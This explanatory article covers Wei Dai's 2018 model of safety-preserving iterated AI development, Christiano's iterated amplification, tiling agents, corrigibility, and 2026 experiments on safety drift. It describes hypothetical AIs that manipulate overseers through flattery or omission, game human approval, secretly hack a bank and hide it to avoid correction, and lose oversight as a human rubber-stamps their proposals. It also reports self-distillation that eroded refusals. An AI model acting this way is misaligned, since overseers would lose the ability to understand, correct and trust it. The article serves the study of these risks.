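# Wei Dai's general model of safety-oriented AI development

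## What did Wei Dai propose?

Wei Dai's general model of safety-oriented AI development describes how people might build increasingly capable AI systems while keeping the process safe throughout. A team of humans and AIs repeatedly builds a new AI and adds it to the team, each time preserving some property that makes the team safe. Dai (2018) proposed the model in *A general model of safety-oriented AI development*, a short post published on LessWrong on 11 June 2018.

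Dai is a computer engineer known mostly for work in cryptography. Dai wrote the Crypto++ library, co-proposed the VMAC message authentication algorithm, and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. Dai also belonged to several mailing lists on technology and the future, including SL4, where Dai exchanged views with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

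The post is about a problem that arises when AIs help build other AIs. Today's systems become part of the team that designs tomorrow's, so a fault in one can carry over to the next. The people in charge must therefore get the first system right and also prevent such faults as the team keeps changing. Dai generalised the model from iterated amplification, a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which a human working with many copies of an AI oversees the training of the next one.

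### Alignment, induction and invariants

In the sense that matters most for Dai's model, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what the people it serves want it to do. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how alignment work can backfire, instead defines alignment as the extent to which AI systems act as their developer intended. A coding assistant that misreads a request and deletes the wrong file while trying to help is aligned under the first definition but falls short under the second. The second definition also makes alignment a matter of degree, so alignment can fade gradually. Dai did not choose between definitions and wrote only of "safety/alignment properties".

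The argument that such a property could last is modeled on mathematical induction, a method for proving that a statement holds for every whole number. The mathematician first proves the statement for the starting case, then proves that whenever it holds for one case, it also holds for the next.

An invariant is a property that holds at the start of a process and that every step preserves. The colour of a chess bishop's square is an example. Bishops move only diagonally, and a diagonal move always ends on a square of the same colour, so we know without watching the game that a bishop that starts on a light square will be on a light square after any number of moves.

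Programmers use invariants to reason about loops, the parts of a program that repeat until some condition is met. An invariant is a statement that is true before the loop begins and that each pass keeps true. When the loop ends, the programmer knows that the statement is still true and that the stopping condition holds. Dai's model has the same structure, but its loop includes people.

An invariant can also leave out useful information. A player can't tell whether the opponent is about to take the bishop just from knowing that it stands on a light square.

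### The model step by step

The process begins with a team of one or more humans and zero or more AIs. Dai had in mind human researchers, programmers, trainers and overseers, with the AIs as assistants. Since the team can start with no AIs, the process can begin with ordinary AI research, in which people build a system without AI help. Dai describes the AIs as assistants only "initially", which allows them to take on larger roles later.

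In each round, the team develops a new AI and adds it to the team, and the enlarged team carries out the next round. The model differs from a plain sequence of product releases, in which each new system goes to customers and the team of developers stays the same.

The rounds continue until AI technology reaches maturity. Dai did not define maturity, but presumably it is the point when another round would no longer produce a much more capable AI. Safety comes from certain properties of the team that the development process maintains from one round to the next. Dai did not say what these properties are or how the team would maintain them.

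Dai used no symbols, but a few make the logic easier to inspect. Call the starting team T(0), the team after one round T(1), and the team after n rounds T(n). Let P stand for the chosen safety property, or for several of them together. The argument then runs:

1. T(0) satisfies P.
2. For every n, if T(n) satisfies P, then T(n+1) satisfies P.
3. Therefore every later team satisfies P.

The second line is the inductive step, and nearly all the difficulty is in it. The first line is easier, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. For example, if P requires that no one on the team would misuse a powerful AI, a team of three humans might not satisfy P even before it has built anything.

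The conclusion is only that P lasts, which does not by itself imply safety. A good outcome also depends on a premise Dai left unstated, that P is strong enough for a team satisfying it to produce acceptable results. The property "the team includes at least one human" holds at the start, and every round preserves it as long as nobody dismisses the last human, but it is compatible with almost any disaster. "No member of the team ever makes a mistake" would surely be strong enough, but no team has ever satisfied it. A usable P has to lie between the two, and Dai agreed in the comments that finding one would be very hard and might be impossible.

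P also has to be strong enough to make the conduct of each intermediate team acceptable, because an AI could do a great deal of damage well before technological maturity. In one respect, the model is less demanding than a mathematical proof by induction, because the development process has to work only for as many rounds as it takes to reach maturity, rather than for infinitely many cases.

### A property of the whole team

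Dai placed the safety properties "on the team". The inductive step therefore requires that the team, humans included, still satisfies P after the new AI joins, which is different from requiring that the new AI itself be aligned. A team might safely include an AI that cuts corners if other members reliably catch its errors. It might also stop being safe even though each AI on it behaves well when tested alone.

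The second possibility is more surprising, and an invented example with three rounds shows how it could happen. The team starts with a researcher and an overseer. The property they want to preserve is that the overseer knows what the team is about to run and can stop it. This is simple at first, because the researcher writes the code for training AI systems and the overseer reads all of it before anything runs.

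In the first round the two of them build the Coder, an AI that writes training code on request. They test it, find that it does what they ask, and add it to the team. But the Coder writes in an afternoon what used to take the researcher a month, and the overseer can't read that fast, so a well-behaved Coder isn't enough to preserve the property. The team agrees to limit the Coder's daily output to what the overseer can read, which preserves the property but slows development considerably.

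The researcher, the overseer and the Coder next build the Reviewer, an AI that reads the Coder's work, summarizes it for the overseer on one page in plain English, and flags anything odd. The team then lifts the daily limit. The overseer now learns about the Coder's work mainly through the Reviewer, so the property depends on the summaries being accurate. Each week, the overseer still reads a few files in full and compares them with the summaries. With this check, the second round also preserves the property.

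The third round adds the Planner, which chooses experiments and argues for them. After two hundred good proposals in a row, the overseer stops doing the weekly comparison and approves new proposals within seconds. By now the property has failed, because the overseer still has the authority to stop an experiment but no longer knows what the experiments are. The failure comes from this change in the overseer. None of the AIs has lied or disobeyed, and each would pass its original tests again.

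A team that looked only at its newest AI would miss this. One commenter on Dai's post praised the model for this reason, writing that it prompts people to consider how humans and AIs interact at every step. The commenter had the risks of manipulation and moral hazard in mind.

In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences or catch the mistake. The overseer's lapse is a mild case, because having a Reviewer to spot problems makes reading the code in person come to seem unnecessary. Access to AIs as capable as the Coder and Planner could also tempt the researcher to use them for private ends.

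In a slightly different version of this example, the Planner could learn to manipulate the overseer without anyone intending it. If the team trained the Planner by rewarding it each time the overseer approved a proposal, training would favour whatever wording wins approval. That might mean clear explanations, but it might equally mean flattery or silence about the drawbacks. A test of the Planner's technical judgement wouldn't reveal the problem, since the proposed experiments could still be sensible. To find it, the team would have to watch the Planner and the overseer work together.

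Dai returned to the human side of AI safety in December 2018 with two posts, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". LessWrong's topic page *Human-AI Safety* lists both.

### Is the model trivial?

Another commenter was less impressed, and asked what the model adds to the claim that the whole is safe if all its parts are safe. The commenter compared it to saying that a mathematical proof is valid if all its steps are valid, which is true but almost useless to someone who doesn't know which steps are valid.

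Dai accepted the comparison and used it to defend the model. Dai argued that the concept of a mathematical proof is useful to anyone who has never come across it, though learning anything more specific requires looking at particular proofs. Likewise, the general concept of safe AI development is useful to someone who hadn't thought of it, and anyone who wants to know which steps are safe can examine the particular proposals people have made. Dai had opened the post by warning that it might be trivial or obvious to many readers.

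The force of the objection depends on what "parts" means. If the parts are the members of the team, the objection gets the model wrong. In the example, each AI on the team passed its tests, yet the team still lost its safety property, so safe members don't guarantee a safe team. If the parts are the rounds, the commenter is right. Under the model, a process is safe when each round preserves a sufficient property, but the model doesn't help show that any actual round does so. One reader also raised two related complaints, that the model shifts the problem elsewhere and that the properties of a team tend to drift.

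The model's breadth gives some further support to the charge that it is trivial. Dai's description sets no minimum number of rounds, so it covers a group that builds one extremely powerful AI, works alongside it and never builds another. Almost any AI project would fit on those terms. The model is distinctive only when there are several rounds and the earlier AIs do real work in the later ones, because otherwise no system's safety depends on the state of a team that earlier AIs helped to form.

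Dai's defence seems fair for a post with such modest aims. A general form can't show that a plan is sound, but a critic can use it to decide what to check. Someone who proposes building safe AI in stages should explain which property is meant to last, why the first team has it, why each round preserves it, and why having it is good enough. A proposal may describe its training methods in detail and still fail to explain one of these.

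### Reception and name

Rohin Shah (2018) summarised Dai's post on 18 June in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, a weekly digest of AI safety research, and placed it among the issue's three highlights. This was the first issue to appear after Dai posted. Shah described the model in one sentence, as a team of humans and AIs that continually develops more AIs and adds them to the team "while inductively preserving alignment". This is slightly narrower than Dai's wording, which also admits safety properties that aren't forms of alignment, such as the overseer's ability to stop an experiment.

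Shah was glad that someone had finally written the idea down. Shah had already been using it often in private, under the name "induction hammer", and had found it quite helpful to think about which properties a team could best preserve inductively. This is one researcher's account of a way of thinking, and it isn't evidence that the method would work. It partly supports both sides of the dispute about triviality, because Shah had already had the idea, as Dai suspected other researchers might, but still found it useful.

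Dai also thought the model might deserve a name if nobody had already described it, and suggested "Iterated Safety-Invariant AI-Assisted AI Development". "Iterated" refers to the rounds, "safety-invariant" to the property each round must preserve, and "AI-assisted" to the AIs on the development team. Dai invited readers to suggest a pithier name.

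## How do iterated amplification and self-improving AI fit the model?

Dai generalised his model from iterated amplification (IDA), so IDA should fit it if any proposal does. Christiano designed IDA to avoid a trade-off in training AI. Developers can reward a system for good results and let it find its own methods, which may give it abilities no human has. But nobody can write down everything people care about, so the system learns to pursue an approximation, and even a close approximation could be disastrous if the system is very capable. Training the system to copy a human expert is safer, but the copy will only be about as capable as the expert. IDA is meant to start from this safer kind of training and still produce a system well beyond human ability.

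### How iterated amplification works

Suppose the goal is a superhuman personal assistant. A human, H, trains a first assistant, A[0], to write emails and arrange meetings as H would, for example by imitation. The scheme assumes that A[0] becomes nearly as good as H at this work, which was far beyond imitation learning in 2018. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster and H can use many copies at once.

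H then does the job with the copies' help. One copy finds a time for the client's regular team meeting, another chooses the client's lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines their answers. This step is called amplification, and Amplify(H, A[0]) stands for the system of H, the copies and aids such as an external memory. This system makes better decisions than H could alone, but it is slow and uses a lot of resources.

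The next step, distillation, makes the improvement cheap. A training procedure called Distill produces a new assistant, A[1], that quickly reproduces what Amplify(H, A[0]) does. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], this stronger arrangement oversees the training of A[2], and so on. In general:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The scheme resembles AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure amplifies the network by exploring where those moves lead and choosing a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program then distils the search into the network by training it to predict the search's choices, which improves the next search.

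The resemblance is limited because AlphaGo Zero's search is a fixed algorithm, while H decides how to divide each new task. Go also has rules that determine who won. Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build one from human answers to small questions.

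For IDA to work, Distill must preserve alignment, so that the faster assistant doesn't pick up aims of its own or lose anything important that H values. Amplify must also preserve alignment, so that many aligned copies working together don't start pursuing something none of them intended. At least some human experts must also be able to keep becoming more capable by delegating, without limit. These conditions probably aren't sufficient.

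The 2018 experiments are relevant only to the last condition, and only on a small scale. OpenAI tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with a simple algorithm in place of the human. The system did about as well as one trained directly on the correct answers, although it had seen only how to combine small pieces of a solution. This result is encouraging for dividing up neat problems, but it is not evidence that either procedure preserves alignment, because a shortest-path problem gives a system no way to be misaligned.

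### Team, round and invariant

In the notation used for Dai's model, the team T(n) is H together with copies of A[n]. A round consists of a Distill step followed by an Amplify step, and the property P is alignment with H. IDA then divides the inductive step into two claims:

1. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, then A[n+1] is aligned.
2. If A[n+1] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n+1]) is aligned.

Separating the claims is useful because either can be false while the other is true. Training might distort what a good team was doing, or a good assistant might become part of a bad team.

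IDA also fits the model loosely because it replaces a team member each round, while Dai's team adds one. After fifty rounds, IDA's team is still one human and many copies of a single assistant. This makes the team's safety easier to reason about, but it means an older AI with a long record can't stay on the team to check the newer ones, as it could in Dai's version.

The human's job is also narrower. Dai had in mind researchers and programmers who could change how they build the next AI, whereas H divides up tasks inside a training procedure that other people wrote. The rounds may not be separate projects either, since Christiano expected the iteration to run in parallel with ordinary machine-learning training and to take no longer. That may leave people little time to stop and inspect each assistant.

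### Why critics found it hard to knock down

Dai came to the general model by trying and failing to criticize Christiano's approach, IDA. It seemed "very hard to knock down", Dai wrote, because whenever someone faulted a technique or the safety invariant, there was always a list of alternatives. Sometimes Dai thought of the alternatives while trying to make the criticism. Dai eventually decided this was to be expected, since IDA is one of many similar ways to develop AI safely, and suspected that Christiano might already think of IDA as a whole cluster of such approaches.

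Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains his objections with Christiano's replies inserted. One objection was that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. Yudkowsky illustrated this with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces replies that read like a fluent speaker's. Yudkowsky added that this person couldn't use the room to order a favourite dish, because they wouldn't know which symbols were about food. For the same reason, the person's good intentions couldn't guide the room's replies.

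IDA might have many well-meaning assistants work on parts of a problem that none of them understands. Yudkowsky imagined assistants who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and getting as far as algebra. He questioned how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based way of training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a program that none of them understood. In that case, their good intentions wouldn't control what the program did.

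Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimisation, but said the proposal didn't assume otherwise. Christiano thought misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, as when a process searches hard for a high score and finds a harmful way to get it, and not simply from combining parts. The plan was to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing any, and repeat. The invariant a critic has to attack is then the absence of harmful optimisation anywhere in the team, rather than the good intentions of each member. Christiano thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

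Dai had raised a related problem in April 2018. Christiano wanted the AI to be corrigible, which roughly means helping the user and keeping them informed and in control. He also wanted to show human overseers only small pieces of a task, because a long or strange input might manipulate whoever read it. Dai doubted that these aims were compatible. A translator who saw one word at a time couldn't use much of what they know about translating whole sentences in context. Dai suspected that people likewise can't spell out how to be corrigible, and can apply what they know only to a whole request from a user they can picture. Overseers who saw only fragments would therefore take requests too literally. The AI could try to learn the rest from other people, but large questions might corrupt those people, and small ones would miss most of what they know.

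Christiano replied that some of these errors would be failures of competence. Suppose a user asks an AI to make money and it secretly hacks a bank, not realising that the user would object. Christiano considered this a bad mistake but not incorrigible behaviour, unless the AI had kept the theft secret to avoid correction. Christiano granted that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that a long computation can be unaligned even if the person carrying it out is aligned. Christiano suggested two possible repairs, strengthening the invariant or changing the structure of amplification. Both were substitutions of the kind Dai described two months later.

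### Imitation or reward

The distillation method can also be changed, and the choice makes a large difference to safety. Suppose A[0] does nothing and H always works with two copies of the latest assistant. If Distill produces exact imitations, A[1] imitates one human, A[2] imitates a human with two such helpers (three humans in all), and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. After ten rounds, the assistant imitates 1,023 people. It may still make their mistakes, and a large enough group could run into the Chinese Room problem, but the training itself has added nothing harmful.

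Distill might instead train A[n+1] to earn high scores from H and the copies of A[n]. The new assistant would then learn to do whatever scores well, including anything that fools the scorers. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Christiano's proposal interested Yudkowsky mainly because exact imitation might avoid such problems.

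Exact imitation may be harder than superhuman performance. As Yudkowsky pointed out, it would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and didn't plan to rely on it. Instead, Christiano planned for a smarter overseer, the amplified team, to inspect the weaker system's thinking for harmful side effects, while other techniques guarded against its worst possible behaviour. Christiano later named training on the overseer's approval as the preferred approach to distillation. The version of IDA with the simplest safety argument is therefore not the one Christiano expected people to build, and the preferred version depends heavily on the team's ability to check its successor.

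### Is the flexibility a strength?

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that the proposal had too many "free variables". Christiano could answer each objection, but the answer seemed to make some other difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky saw no single setting of the variables at which the whole scheme worked. For example, exact imitation gives the best safety argument but takes too many resources, and relaxing it reduces the resources needed but weakens the argument. Similarly, having each assistant work for only a short time makes it practical to collect enough training examples but limits how much any assistant can understand.

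In 2018, IDA was openly a template whose Amplify and Distill procedures nobody had fully specified. Such a proposal is hard to refute. Suppose a scheme has three unspecified procedures and five candidates for each, which makes 125 possible versions. A critic who rules out one candidate eliminates 25 versions and leaves 100. The proposal can therefore survive many sound criticisms even if none of the versions would work, so its survival is weak evidence that it is safe.

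Vague terms make the problem worse, because a critic can hardly show that a process fails to preserve a property that nobody can define precisely. Dai later admitted that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano admitted that he had no simple definition of it.

Still, evidence could weaken the case for IDA. One early idea was to train a million predictors and use disagreements among them to expose the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this would be unacceptable, thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless, and had already grown pessimistic about a less computationally demanding form of the idea. Christiano also named results that would count against the whole approach. If someone showed that overseers can't get enough insight into the systems they train, or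 that no technique can make those systems reliable, Christiano would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

When Christiano invited criticism of IDA, a convincing objection had to make an informal case that some problem was insurmountable. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to abandon the research, but someone deciding whether to run the process needs to see one complete version in which all the parts work together. IDA's flexibility justifies studying it further, but it is a poor reason to rely on it. Yudkowsky took much the same view. He thought the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence, yet he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

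### Self-improvement by proof

Dai's other example was safe recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one, and so on. Humans are on the team at the start but may contribute little to later rounds. A precise version of this idea predates IDA. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on "tiling" agents, which build slightly better versions of themselves that then do the same.

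These agents take an action only if they have formally proved that it will either achieve their goal or change nothing of importance, and building a successor counts as an action. Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) explains why the proof about a successor has to be general: a successor whose actions its parent could predict exactly would hardly be smarter than the parent. The parent must therefore prove that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, and that whatever the successor proves is true. In Dai's terms, the invariant is that every agent in the chain acts only on sound proofs that its actions serve the original goal. The parent's proof supplies the inductive step, whereas in IDA there is only a hope that the training method preserves alignment.

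Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is an obstacle here. It applies to any formal system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and it says that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S. If T could prove that conditional for every S, including falsehoods such as 0 = 1, it would prove the falsehoods too and be inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are sound. But if parent and child both reason in T, the parent has to prove this about T before it can trust the child.

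A parent can vouch for a child that reasons in a weaker system. But each generation would then be mathematically weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around this obstacle. In one, the rules of proof contain an unspecified number k. When a child proves an action safe for k steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1. Since k can be arbitrarily large, so can the number of generations. But it isn't clear what k would mean for a real agent.

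In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Nik Weaver (2013) suggested letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) got a basic form of tiling to work by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. The obstacle also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two replacements that avoid it.

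People disagree about how much this matters for actual AI. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described the obstacle as a first precise problem for starting to study stable self-modification, and said the claim was not that it would block AI. One sceptic in the same discussion doubted that an AI could prove its own modifications safe, or would need to. Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky in 2018, thought that work on tiling agents looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties", such as recognising which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. His criticism seems right for systems trained by machine learning, since a perfect logic of self-trust wouldn't reveal what goals such a system had learned.

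Proof can still protect narrower properties. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes self-modifying programs in which each proposed change must come with a proof, which a small trusted checker examines before the change takes effect. A language model can write both the change and the proof without having to be trusted. Amin demonstrated this on an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that could rewrite its own rules. The checker accepted a change that let a number multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

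In Amin's example, changes may extend the original language but may not alter what already worked. This invariant is precise enough for a machine to check after every change. Alignment and corrigibility have no comparably precise definition, so a checker of this kind can't yet test for the properties IDA has to preserve.

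## Can a safety property last through many rounds?

A team of people and AIs rarely has properties as precise as the one Amin's checker protects. One commenter on Dai's post called such a team a "soft" self-improving entity, and expected most of its invariants to be soft too and to drift over many rounds. Dai agreed, and in the same reply expressed doubts about finding a usable invariant.

An overseer's understanding of a team's plans is a matter of degree, unlike the color of a bishop's square, which is either light or dark. People checking a soft property like this have to judge whether it still holds well enough, and the easiest comparison is with the previous round. Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer understands 2% less of the team's work after each round. Nobody notices a loss that small, so every round passes the check, but after 50 rounds the overseer understands only about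 36% as much as at the start. Comparing each new team with the original one would expose the decline, but only if the original standard still makes sense, and it is hard to say what it would mean to understand a superhuman AI's research plan as well as one once understood a colleague's code.

Another commenter illustrated the problem with a bicycle. A rider who is safe at 20 km/h trains until 21 km/h is safe too, then 22, and so on. The rider could reach any speed by this reasoning. But the chance of an accident rises steeply with speed, so there will be a fatal crash somewhere between 100 and 200 km/h. The commenter concluded that AI developers should aim to avoid disasters and stop trying to preserve "safety", which the commenter saw as only a description of driving habits. That conclusion seems too quick, since a team trying to avoid disasters still needs to know what to keep true from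 one round to the next. But the example shows why a long record of safe steps can be poor evidence about the next one.

Something similar happens in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier findings that don't fit a gradual loss of safety. In some experiments, models stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly. In another, changing a particular 3% of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) destroyed its safe behaviour, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

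### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

The inductive step can also fail without any drift, as Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued in 2018 after a discussion with Christiano about IDA. In Armstrong's deliberately simplified account, each assistant A[n] checks that A[n+1] is still aligned, and the chain of checks goes back to a human. But A[n] may be "nice" only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain plans, so a successor with the same aims and more ability could behave quite differently.

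A commenter gave the example of an AI that doesn't care how much energy it uses. It starts at one watt and uses ten times more after each round of self-improvement. For most of the first ten rounds nobody has reason to object, but by the tenth it is using ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. After nine more rounds it would be using a billion times as much. The AI's indifference to energy never changed, and anyone checking its early behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

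Christiano confirmed to Armstrong that he meant something stronger by alignment. An aligned AI takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses more capable AIs in a way that preserves alignment, including their own ability to preserve it, and so on up the chain. This definition passes the inductive step because it includes that step as a requirement, but it makes the starting point much harder to establish. The humans must be confident that A[0] behaves well and that it and every later AI in the chain will judge its successor correctly. Armstrong found this far less intuitive than niceness, and it's difficult to see how anyone would test a first assistant for it.

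Armstrong expected any intuitive definition of alignment to lead to one of four outcomes:

1. The property doesn't pass the inductive step.
2. The property already contains a full account of what people value, so the induction works but adds nothing.
3. The property passes and the induction does some work, but the property is too narrow to guarantee a good result.
4. The property passes, the induction does some work and the result is good, but the process needs only one or two rounds.

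Armstrong thought the last outcome was less likely than the others. When a commenter asked for an example, he described developers who have a goal that would be safe once they had solved a few specific problems. To solve them, the developers build a few levels of more capable AI under physical or motivational constraints. If Armstrong's list is complete, a long chain of rounds is either unsafe or unnecessary, which would remove much of the reason for using Dai's model.

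The same commenter doubted that the list was complete. The list seems right for an AI that maximises a simple formula for what is good, since the formula is either already correct or not, but the early systems in IDA needn't work that way. An AI could want to help people, know that it doesn't yet know how, ask them for feedback and defer to them when appropriate. It might take many rounds to learn what people value, and its deference would keep it safe in the meantime. The induction would then be useful because it would preserve a fairly simple property until the AI had learned a much more complicated one.

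This is a good reply to the claim that only four outcomes are likely. It answers Armstrong's original worry less well, because an AI might defer to people only while it is too weak to do anything else. The commenter claimed only that the idea was plausible.

### Small risks over many rounds

Even a property that nearly always passes the inductive step may not last. Another reply to Armstrong used the example of a property with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round. If failures are independent and a lost property never comes back, the chance of surviving n rounds is 0.999ⁿ. That is about 99% after ten rounds, 90% after 100 and 37% after 1,000.

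The 99.9% is made up, and the two assumptions matter as much as the number. Suppose instead that the method has a 0.1% chance of having a flaw that ruins the first round, and otherwise always works. The first round is as risky as before, but the probability of surviving all 1,000 rounds is now 99.9%. The bicycle example, however, suggests that the risk per round rises as the AIs become more capable. If so, an estimate from early rounds would be too optimistic about later ones.

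The commenter saw a dilemma in choosing how large each step should be. Small steps keep each AI close in ability to the one that checks it, which should make each round safer, but they also require more rounds and so create more chances to fail.

Smaller rounds reduce the total risk only if the risk per round shrinks faster than the number of rounds grows. Suppose a project would take ten rounds, each with a 1% risk, for a total risk of just under 10%. If the same progress is divided into 100 rounds with a 0.1% risk each, the total hardly changes. If the risk per round falls only to 0.5%, the total rises to about 39%. If it falls to 0.01%, the total drops to about 1%.

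Some risks probably don't shrink when the steps get smaller. A programmer can introduce a bug or a thief can steal the model in any round. The table below gives an invented example with two kinds of risk. One comes from the gap in ability between an AI and its successor, and becomes a hundred times smaller when the steps are ten times smaller. The other is the same in every round.

| Rounds | Risk per round from the gap in ability | Fixed risk per round | Total risk |
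|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | about 10% |

With these numbers, 100 rounds is much safer than 10 or 1,000. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a developer can't use the example to decide how many rounds to plan. But it does show that the advice to "go slowly, in small steps" is incomplete unless it includes reducing the risks that come with every step.

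### Can a team correct its own drift?

The calculation changes if a later round can repair what an earlier one damaged. Christiano argued for this possibility in *Corrigibility* (June 2017), a year before Dai's post. An ordinary agent prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

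Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning a region of possible AIs from which the process tends to move towards acceptable ones. He compared AI development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides bring the walker back after a small mistake, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. The AIs' values might still drift as the team becomes more capable, but the team would keep trying to correct them unless the drift became large enough to break corrigibility itself.

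Suppose each round adds one unit of error. Without correction, the total reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If each round also removes 20% of the error left from earlier rounds, the total never exceeds five units, because 20% of five is one unit, which is as much as each round adds.

Now suppose that correction stops working once the error reaches eight units. A team that removes 20% per round stays below this limit indefinitely. A team that removes only 10% would otherwise level off at ten units, so it crosses the limit in the sixteenth round, and its errors then accumulate unchecked. Even the first team could fail if one bad round added four or five units at once. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that correction has to be strong enough for the errors that actually occur.

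Christiano called the argument a simplification, "not at all formal", and accepted that some small changes to an AI would still push it out of the basin of corrigibility. He hoped to design agents whose likely successors would all stay inside it. He also accepted that an AI which learns corrigibility from training could fail in the same ways as other learned behaviour, so corrigibility wouldn't by itself protect against unreliable learning. In the 2018 discussion with Dai, he still considered it an open question whether corrigibility creates a basin, and in what sense.

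Later critics focused on what does the correcting. One wrote that the system has to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to keep steering towards it even as learning changes the system. Another commenter compared the basin to a space probe reachable only by radio. As long as the probe can receive new software, engineers can fix almost any fault in it, including an awkward choice of programming language. But if they accidentally send software that doesn't work, the probe won't respond to any later signal. Corrigibility is like the probe's receiver because people need it to be working in order to repair it.

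### What experiments have found

Nobody seems to have tested the full process, in which a team repeatedly builds a new AI, checks it and adds it to the team. A survey of self-improving AI, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats it as an open question how safety requirements persist over long sequences of updates. But several experiments in 2026 tested parts of the process.

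The most worrying result comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), in which a model repeatedly taught itself. In each round, the researchers gave the model extra text with each prompt, then trained it to respond the same way without that text. The updated model became the teacher for the next round. The prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. In one version, the extra text was just the word "Excellent".

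After many rounds, the models complied with far more harmful requests, including ones they hadn't seen in training. On a test of 440 such requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. These figures come from each model's worst stage of training, so they show how far compliance can rise rather than where it usually ends up. The models kept their ability to do mathematics and follow ordinary instructions, so a team that tested only for useful abilities would have missed the change.

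Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that neither random harmless prompts nor the extra text "Do not help with my request" caused the effect, but harmless prompts chosen by a special search did. Larger Qwen3 models deteriorated more than smaller ones. The experiment shows that errors can accumulate over many rounds even when the training material gives a reviewer little reason for alarm. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's ravine, because the model didn't help decide how its successor was trained and nobody corrected it between rounds.

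Stated values can be much more stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it and left a note for the next version or declared itself finished. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts across 54 runs, and were still there after more than 100 versions in the longest run, which Stroganov had extended by hand. But the underlying model stayed the same throughout each run, and the study measured the values written in the prompts, which may differ from how the models would behave.

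A team might also pass on a trait without knowing it. In subliminal learning, a teacher model is instructed to love wolves, for example, and then writes only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the preference, although a person reading them would find no trace of it. If this happened reliably, inspecting the training data wouldn't be enough to stop a fault from spreading.

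*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. In one setting, 50% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only 13% did without that prompt, against a baseline of 9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights alone. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Hidden inheritance therefore looks like an unreliable way for faults to spread, at least in the small open models studied in detail.

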